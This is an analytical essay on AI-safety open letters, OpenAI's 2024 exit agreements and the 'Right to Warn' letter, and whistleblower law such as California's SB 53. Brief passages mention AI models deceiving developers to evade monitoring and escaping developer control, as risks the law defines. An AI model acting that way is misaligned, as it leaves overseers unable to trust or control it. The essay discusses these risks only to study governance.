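The Future of Life Institute moved on to other methods. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI safety rules. In March Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps, a much more immediate problem than superintelligence.

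### Broad statements and precise demands

Each letter involved a trade-off between breadth of support and precision. The pause letter was the most precise. It named a model, a minimum period and the people who had to act, so it was clear within weeks that they had refused. Its specific terms also drew criticism. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute replied that a limit on the computing power used in training could serve as the test, but the letter had not set one.

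The extinction statement committed signatories to no specific action, so a company could sign it and then develop AI faster, slower or at the same speed without contradicting it. That made it easy to quote, and both Sunak and von der Leyen could cite it in support of plans they favoured.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sounds much stricter than it is. It does not name anyone to judge whether scientists agree or whether public support is sufficient. It describes systems that greatly outperform everyone on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the definition in Hardin's press release requires only "most" of them. Signatories also read the statement differently. One described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal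 to require adequate safety measures.

The lack of a concrete short-term policy isn't necessarily a flaw. The blogger thezvi argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that creating common knowledge of opposition is worth doing even without one. But somebody then has to write the policy, and a coalition that agreed on one sentence may not agree on the details.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also made precise demands in a 2024 paper. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and called for strict rules that would take effect automatically once AI reached set levels of capability. These demands were specific enough for an auditor to check the spending and a legislator to draft the rules. But the paper had 25 authors, and someone who runs an AI company would find it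 much harder to sign a demand for a third of the research budget than a general warning.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, as evidence of AI's risks. Three days after the letter was published, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In their view, the letter's imagined risks came from longtermism, a philosophy concerned with the far future. They called it a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI does now.

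Gebru and colleagues listed three such harms: exploitation of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to phrases like "powerful digital minds", because people who think of an AI system as an agent may blame it for the damage rather than the company that built it. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected, such as artists, gig workers and migrants facing automated border controls, to have a say.

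Their claim that the letter addressed none of these harms is too strong, since it raised propaganda and job losses and called for watermarks and liability. The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive" and that it had supported the AI Act and other work on present harms. That answers the charge that the institute was indifferent to present harms, but its letter could still have drawn attention away from them.

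Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, partly tested whether this happens. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

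Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that headlines about existential risk from AI made people think it more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study that concern rose slightly. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

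The one contrary result came from the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third and largest study, so the earlier result may well have been due to chance.

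The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction leaves readers less able to worry about other harms. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions immediately after people read a few headlines, and the critics' more serious complaint is about institutions, because ministries have limited staff and summits have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

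The evidence from 2023 is mixed on whether warnings about extinction distracted from present harms. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* called the Bletchley summit's focus on the most advanced models disappointing, and argued that groups focused on catastrophe already had plenty of money and press attention. In Washington the same year, labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House on present harms, and Biden's executive order covered these as well as safety tests. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that extinction talk could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms; campaigners can avoid all three fairly easily.

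### Public opinion and voters' priorities

Many Americans were already worried about AI when the extinction statement appeared. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a recent poll in which 61% said AI threatened humanity's future. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% of respondents to a 2023 survey agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people apparently agreed with both statements, which suggests that they had not thought about the issue much.

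The Future of Life Institute released its own national poll with the 2025 statement. In the poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the last figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because people can reject the status quo or have no opinion without opposing a race.

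These surveys asked different questions, so the change from 61% in 2023 to 64% in 2025 does not show whether concern rose. The surveys do show that a majority will endorse caution when a pollster proposes it.

Agreeing with a survey statement about AI risk is very different from voting on the issue. In the 2023 survey 72.4% agreed that AI safety was one of the most important issues in the world, but it was easy to agree because the question didn't make people choose between AI and, say, the price of food. Even among AI risks, most people rank extinction well below concrete problems such as losing their jobs, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), and participants in the Zurich experiments had similar priorities. Exit polls, like those at the November 2026 midterms, are a better guide for politicians, because pollsters can ask people who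 have just voted which issues decided their vote. A legislator who sees 64% support for a ban on superintelligence may reasonably conclude that it would be popular to back the ban but safe to ignore it.

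## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter, 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI was making departing employees give up their shares in the company unless they agreed not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the terms within a week. This is the best-documented case of whistleblowing at an AI company, because the contracts became public. Some of the people involved also complained that OpenAI was neglecting safety, but those complaints had much less effect.

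### How the agreements worked

OpenAI, which investors then valued at about $80 billion, gave its staff much of their pay as equity, or part-ownership of the company. Equity "vests" in stages, and people in Silicon Valley normally think of vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid.

OpenAI's exit paperwork gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity. The accompanying agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Piper (2024), who saw a copy, reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that they were also barred from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who signed and later broke it could also lose their equity. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees who said nothing had no complaints or were barred from voicing them.

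In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days rather than 60, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to find a lawyer. Most gave in. When one former employee refused and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be shut out of future tender offers, in which a private company lets its staff sell their shares. Without them, he might have no way to turn his equity into money.

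It isn't clear that a court would have upheld these terms. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, a US labour regulator, had restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, though its decision did not cover supervisors, according to IT Brew (2024). But such a threat can work without a court ruling, because few people with a week to decide will risk millions of dollars on a lawsuit.

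### What refusing could cost

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, while TIME put it at about $2 million. In an online discussion started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth.

If $1.7 million was exactly 85% of what the family had, their total was $2 million. Kokotajlo could have kept all of it by signing and never criticising OpenAI, but he risked being left with $300,000 if he refused. Even a one in ten chance of OpenAI carrying out its threat meant an expected loss of $170,000. If OpenAI had instead excluded him from tender offers, he would still have owned the $1.7 million on paper but might not have been able to spend any of it.

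Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Other people in the discussion wondered whether donors should reimburse him, partly to encourage others to refuse. One suggested paying for a lawsuit instead, because a ruling against OpenAI would help every former employee, including those who had never heard of the donors.

### From Kokotajlo's resignation to OpenAI's reversal

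In 2023 Kokotajlo told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety" and put more time and resources into guarding against AI's risks. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team by email that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement so that he could criticise the company later, though he did not yet know what he wanted to say.

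In mid-May Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike also resigned. They led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Piper's article came out on 17 May, a few days after Sutskever left. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, which Piper's sources described as a change of policy. The next day Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity. He apologised and said he had not known about it.

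On 22 May Vox published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. They included the incorporation papers, signed by Altman on 10 April 2023, of the company that held OpenAI's equity. The papers gave that company broad powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Altman's signature made his apology much less convincing, though it doesn't prove that he had read every clause. Also on 22 May, he and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

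OpenAI backed down on 23 May and told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, so Kokotajlo presumably kept his. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones.

OpenAI's executives said they had noticed the problem about a month earlier and had already begun to fix it, which would place the discovery around the time Kokotajlo left. But that spring an OpenAI representative was still telling a departing employee to sign within seven days, and Altman's first apology offered much less than OpenAI conceded after the second article. The leaks probably made the change faster and broader, even if OpenAI had already started on it.

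### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Its argument was that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to tell governments what they know about the risks. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the risks are not yet regulated. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

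1. They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

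OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle. The fourth was the most demanding because it would sometimes allow leaks. Hilton and colleagues accepted that staff should first try the anonymous process described in the second principle, once their company had set up an adequate one, but did not say who would judge whether it was adequate. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's anonymous integrity hotline. A company-run hotline alone would not meet the second principle, which also requires a route to regulators and an independent body.

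Some readers were disappointed that the letter contained no new facts about any AI system. Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought it gave too much attention to legal protection and too little to AI's effects on society. Platformer ran an article titled *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories could reasonably answer that they could not lawfully say more. Kokotajlo had refused the exit agreement, but he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he accepted when he joined OpenAI. Still, the public had to take the signatories' word that there was something serious to disclose.

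Kokotajlo made one specific allegation to the New York Times. He said he had been told that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. A Microsoft spokesperson denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model, and the article provided no document that could settle the dispute.

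### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, in April 2024, the same month that Kokotajlo resigned. Aschenbrenner said in June that he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and, after a major security incident, had shared it with board members. OpenAI reprimanded him for going to the board.

OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. He said the leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. According to him, it contained nothing confidential, and sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI. He also said the company had told him that he would not have been fired if not for the security memo. OpenAI later denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

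Outsiders can't settle this without the document and OpenAI's internal records. A similar dispute arose in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers say OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

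### The complaint to the SEC and the Senate hearing

In the summer of 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the SEC, the US financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have penalised workers who took concerns to federal regulators, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). SEC rules forbid agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. A seven-page letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, urged the agency to act.

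The whistleblowers also alleged that OpenAI had made employees give up their right to government rewards for tips. They asked the SEC to fine the company for each improper agreement, according to Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs*. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so a complaint like this may produce no public result for years.

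The letter had a quicker effect in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who later introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, gave it to the press. His staff asked OpenAI for records twice in July. Grassley (2024) then wrote to the company to ask whether it had removed the restrictive terms, and requested copies of the new agreements by 15 August as proof. OpenAI had announced the main changes in May, so neither Grassley nor the SEC prompted them.

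On 17 September William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who had signed the June letter, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, as did Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and former employees of Google and Meta. Saunders said there were long periods when hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. His account is consistent with Aschenbrenner's complaint about security, but it also came from a former employee.

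### Resigning, leaking and reporting

People often describe everyone in this story as a whistleblower, but they did quite different things.

Kokotajlo and Leike resigned and gave their reasons. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which is an opinion and reveals no secret. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) is about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which was a similar warning. Someone who resigns this way gives up a job and a future say in the company's decisions, and may break a non-disparagement agreement, but doesn't need to take any documents.

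The former employees who gave Vox the exit papers leaked confidential documents, which provided much better evidence than a resignation statement could but carried a greater legal risk. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI, who explains that California law protects employees from dismissal for whistleblowing only if they go to the government or law enforcement or raise the matter inside the company, not if they go to the press or a private group. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations.

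The SEC complainants reported to a regulator, which is the best-protected choice, and they could do so anonymously. But a regulator can only act on breaches of rules it enforces, and the SEC had no rule against training a powerful model too quickly. The complainants alleged an offence concerning contracts and mentioned the dangers of AI as a reason for urgency.

The difference matters in Aschenbrenner's case because he took a concern to the board, which is an internal report, and also sent a document to outsiders. He might have had a legal claim if OpenAI fired him for the report, provided he had reported a suspected breach of the law, but probably not if it fired him for sharing the document.

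### What changed and what did not

OpenAI's new terms left some gaps. It released former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to criticise them. Mutual provisions are probably more common among senior people, who have the power to negotiate and may know the most. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. When Vox published its second article, OpenAI had not promised that critics could take part in future tender offers. Ordinary confidentiality duties also stayed in force.

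In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. It said it was removing the clauses and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

Former OpenAI staff later criticised the company openly. Fortune reported that in 2025 twelve of them asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. The twelve included Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, another signatory of the 2024 letter. It is hard to know how many would have spoken out under the old exit terms, though Kokotajlo had never signed them.

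There is little sign that the affair changed how OpenAI developed its models. The company disbanded its superalignment team of about 25 people in the same month that it dropped the exit terms. It had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years but, according to Fortune (2024), never kept that promise. In late May OpenAI announced that it had begun training a new flagship model and was forming a safety and security committee.

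By August nearly half of the staff who had worked on AI's long-term risks had left, according to Kokotajlo in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*. In September OpenAI created a "mission alignment" team to promote its aim of benefiting all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company later disbanded that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere.

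### Why the contract was easier to change

Anyone could read the contract clause and see Altman's signature, so OpenAI could not plausibly deny the complaint about it or call it a misunderstanding. The complaint about computing power was much harder to prove, because outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided its computing power. The company could also have said that it still had time, since it was less than a year into a four-year promise.

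The remedy was also simple, since OpenAI only had to delete some wording and send some letters. If it's true that the company had never cancelled anyone's equity, it lost no money by giving up the threat to do so. Keeping the promise to the superalignment team would have meant taking a fifth of its computing power away from products and other research. A demand to "pivot to safety" would have required even bigger changes, and nobody could have said exactly when OpenAI had done enough to meet it.

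The contract also affected every employee with equity, including those with no interest in AI risk. A complaint about safety culture, by contrast, divides the staff, because many of them think the company is careful enough. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company, and its executives needed to keep these employees from leaving for competitors.

Most of what worries AI safety researchers differs from the exit agreement. People could check a leaked test result showing that a model had deceived its developers, but experts might disagree about how dangerous the model was. The remedy might be to delay a product worth billions of dollars, which would cost many employees money.

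## Laws that protect AI whistleblowers, and the record of whistleblowing elsewhere

The "Right to Warn" signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct but not of dangers that break no law. LawAI gives the example of an employee whose tests show that a model can help somebody make a biological weapon. If no law prohibits releasing the model, California's general whistleblower statute does not stop the company from firing the employee for telling the government.

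That statute, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, is otherwise strong. It protects employees in every industry who report a suspected breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. No federal law protects all private-sector workers in this way. Congress has passed separate statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food processing. Courts may also rule a dismissal unlawful if it violates "public policy", but an employee can't easily predict the ruling.

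Trade secret law has a similar gap. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reveals secret test results to warn of a danger that breaks no law may not have that immunity.

Lawmakers can protect reports of danger as well as reports of crime, as New York and Illinois do for employees in every industry. They can also make more dangerous conduct illegal, so that ordinary whistleblower law covers reports of it. California's SB 53 does some of both.

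| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill S.1792 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Still in committee in July 2026 | Applies to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees who handle the most serious risks; other employees only when they report a breach of the law | Current and former employees, and contractors | Employees, contractors, board members, volunteers, job applicants and former staff |
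| For which disclosures | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Substantial dangers to the public, security lapses and breaches of federal law | Breaches of EU law |
| Through which channels | Managers, the Attorney General, federal authorities | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | The employer and regulators; the public in some circumstances |
| With what remedy | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees | The job back, double back pay, damages | Varies by country; the employer has to justify its treatment of the whistleblower |

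### Who can report what under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects people who report a danger that breaks no law only if they are a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of a model that leads to injury or loss of property, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

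It is unclear how many people this definition covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives a broad reading, which includes anyone with some responsibility for information security because stolen model files could cause a critical safety incident, and a narrow reading, which includes only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risk. Courts may have to decide between them, and the Act's requirement that it be interpreted liberally favours the broad reading. Contractors aren't protected unless they work long-term and full-time and can persuade a court to treat them as employees. Outside evaluators aren't protected either.

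The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

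These conditions exclude some serious dangers. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large it is. Nor does a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over many separate incidents. LawAI criticised an earlier draft of SB 53 because it would not have protected an employee who reported that a model gave excellent advice on terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. The final Act appears to have the same gap.

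A covered employee can report a risk before anyone is harmed, and needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) misreads the Act in reporting that in most cases somebody must already have been hurt. Actual injury is part of the definition of most critical safety incidents, but the Act uses that definition to determine whose job makes them a covered employee, not what they can report.

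Under California's AI law, covered employees can take a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The law does not explicitly protect going to the press, even in an emergency. It also does not define "federal authority", and Luskin (2025) points out in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the term may not include members of Congress.

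Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send whoever made the report a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. They must also share reports and responses with directors and officers every quarter, except with any director or officer accused in a report.

A report may not stay anonymous, because only a small group may have access to the channel and the Act doesn't explicitly forbid a company from working out who wrote it. An employee can use the channel if they act in "good faith", but they need "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. Someone who sincerely raised a poorly supported concern could therefore follow the rules, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

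Confidentiality outside the company is also limited. LawAI found no requirement that the Attorney General keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. But SB 53 lets covered employees use an existing state hotline, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

### How SB 53 treats two employees who report the same danger

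Suppose a large developer's tests show that its new model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen that could kill thousands of people. The company has followed its published safety framework and has made no false statements, so it has broken no law. Two employees separately report the results to the Attorney General, and the company fires both. One assessed catastrophic risks, and the other was a product engineer who saw the results while preparing the launch.

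The risk assessor is a covered employee and had reasonable cause to believe the danger existed. In court, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask for a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues, and the order would stay in force if the company appealed.

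The product engineer probably has no claim under SB 53, because assessing these risks was not his job. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect him either, since he reported no breach of the law. He could argue that his dismissal violated public policy, but the outcome would depend on how a judge viewed a new kind of case.

The engineer would be protected if the company's published framework had promised extra safeguards for any model with this ability and the company had released the model without them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so he would be reporting a breach of the law, which any employee can do. He would also be protected if the company had publicly and falsely stated that its tests found nothing of concern. An engineer in his position should therefore compare what the company has published with what it is doing before reporting.

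Neither would have had protection under SB 53 if they had gone to a newspaper instead. In New York, by contrast, the engineer would have a good claim to protection for reporting to the authorities, because state law protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

### Arguments for and against the narrow definition

An earlier version of SB 53 also covered contractors and many more staff, but amendments in September 2025 removed them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the change to San Francisco Public Press. He argued that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly against companies, and that developers had a legitimate interest in keeping their trade secrets.

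SB 53 protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, not leaks to the press, which weakens the concern about trade secrets. Whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General has to consider trade secrets before passing one on to another part of government. Letting the product engineer use the same channels would not have made his report public.

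Another defence is that risk specialists' reports will be better informed, because specialists are best placed to judge whether a danger is real. That is probably true on average, but an engineer may know things a specialist doesn't, such as that a team switched off a safeguard to meet a deadline.

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, objected to any special rule for AI. They argued that existing law drew a clear line at illegal conduct, whereas researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. Their concern about vague standards is reasonable. But they also claimed that existing laws already covered AI safety, and their examples don't support this. The examples included a state law on unsafe working conditions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law aimed mainly at fraud against shareholders.

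Other critics wanted the broader version back. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network told the Public Press that the widest possible definition of a whistleblower was always the most protective. Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage. The Act doesn't require proof, but an employee who has to estimate whether an untested danger could kill more than 50 people may well decide to say nothing.

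The Public Press also compared SB 53 with federal aviation, car and railway laws that protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards. The comparison undermines the claim by Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, that the Act was the first he knew of to protect reports about safety practices that may be legal.

The history of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that narrow definitions can defeat whistleblower claims. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later changed the law to include subsidiaries. If courts read "covered employee" narrowly, early cases under SB 53 could fail in the same way, regardless of what the employees had found.

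### The federal bill

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced S.1792, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 15 May 2025. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, later wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows that the bill was still in committee in July 2026, with no recorded activity. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

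The bill would protect the product engineer in the example above. It does not limit protection to certain job titles or require a minimum number of deaths, and it covers contractors and former employees. Staff could report to Congress as well as to regulators. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement to punish a protected report, or force the employee into private arbitration. An employee who won a case could get the job back, with double back pay, interest and damages.

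Gitau and colleagues support the bill but identify several weaknesses. The most serious is that it protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employee might have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could point to almost any response in its defence. Another weakness is that the bill covers breaches of federal law but not of state law. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would therefore have to rely on California law, unless the report also described a substantial danger.

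Unlike the SEC rule behind the 2024 complaint against OpenAI, the bill would not forbid companies from writing intimidating contracts. A clause could therefore still silence employees who don't know that a court wouldn't enforce it.

Campaigners disagree about whether the law should protect whistleblowers who go public. In their analysis, Gitau and colleagues say the bill should protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch also worked on that analysis, but in their guide to AI whistleblowing law, published the same month, they advise against such a rule because it would be unprecedented in the United States.

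### The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the AI Act extended this protection to reports of breaches of its own rules from August 2026. The Directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, unpaid trainees and job applicants, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer reprisals. If a whistleblower suffers harm after reporting, the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

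The Directive also protects whistleblowers who go to the press or otherwise inform the public if the authorities have not taken appropriate action within the time limit, or if there is good reason to think that the public is in imminent danger. The same applies if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

Like section 1102.5, the Directive mainly covers breaches of law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger is more likely to be illegal in the EU than in the United States. The risk assessor and the product engineer could both report it.

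It is less clear how much this helps staff in San Francisco. Ganz and Koch suggest in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that American insiders might take their concerns to the EU AI Office if no American agency has the expertise to understand them. The Office could use such a report to investigate a model on sale in Europe. But a Californian employee fired in retaliation would probably still have to rely on American law to get the job back.

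### What a remedy is worth

California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large developer under SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat, but Luskin notes that SB 53 does not explicitly provide for back pay or compensatory damages, as other whistleblower laws usually do.

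Equity makes it harder to calculate compensation for whistleblowers who lose their jobs. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to self-reported data cited by Gitau and colleagues. An award that covered only salary would leave out roughly $245,000 to $317,000 for each year of lost work. Courts have sometimes compensated employees for lost equity, but the law is unsettled, and one recent ruling held that stock options are not wages. Staff on work visas who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the country.

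Proving why a company fired someone is often difficult. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the accusation. California law now presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer shows otherwise. But objecting to a risky launch may not count as a protected report if the launch is legal.

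### Who exposes corporate fraud, and what happens to them

The best-known study of whistleblowing in business is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. Journalists and industry-specific regulators also accounted for a larger share than the SEC.

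Of the employee whistleblowers whose names were public, 82% said that as a result they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. This figure comes from a small number of people, and their former employers may have disputed their accounts. The study also left out frauds that never came to light, so it can't show how many employees raised a concern that everyone ignored, or kept quiet because they expected reprisals.

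Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers. This applies to much of health care, because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Neither SB 53 nor S.1792 offers a reward, so an AI whistleblower who wins in court gets compensation at best.

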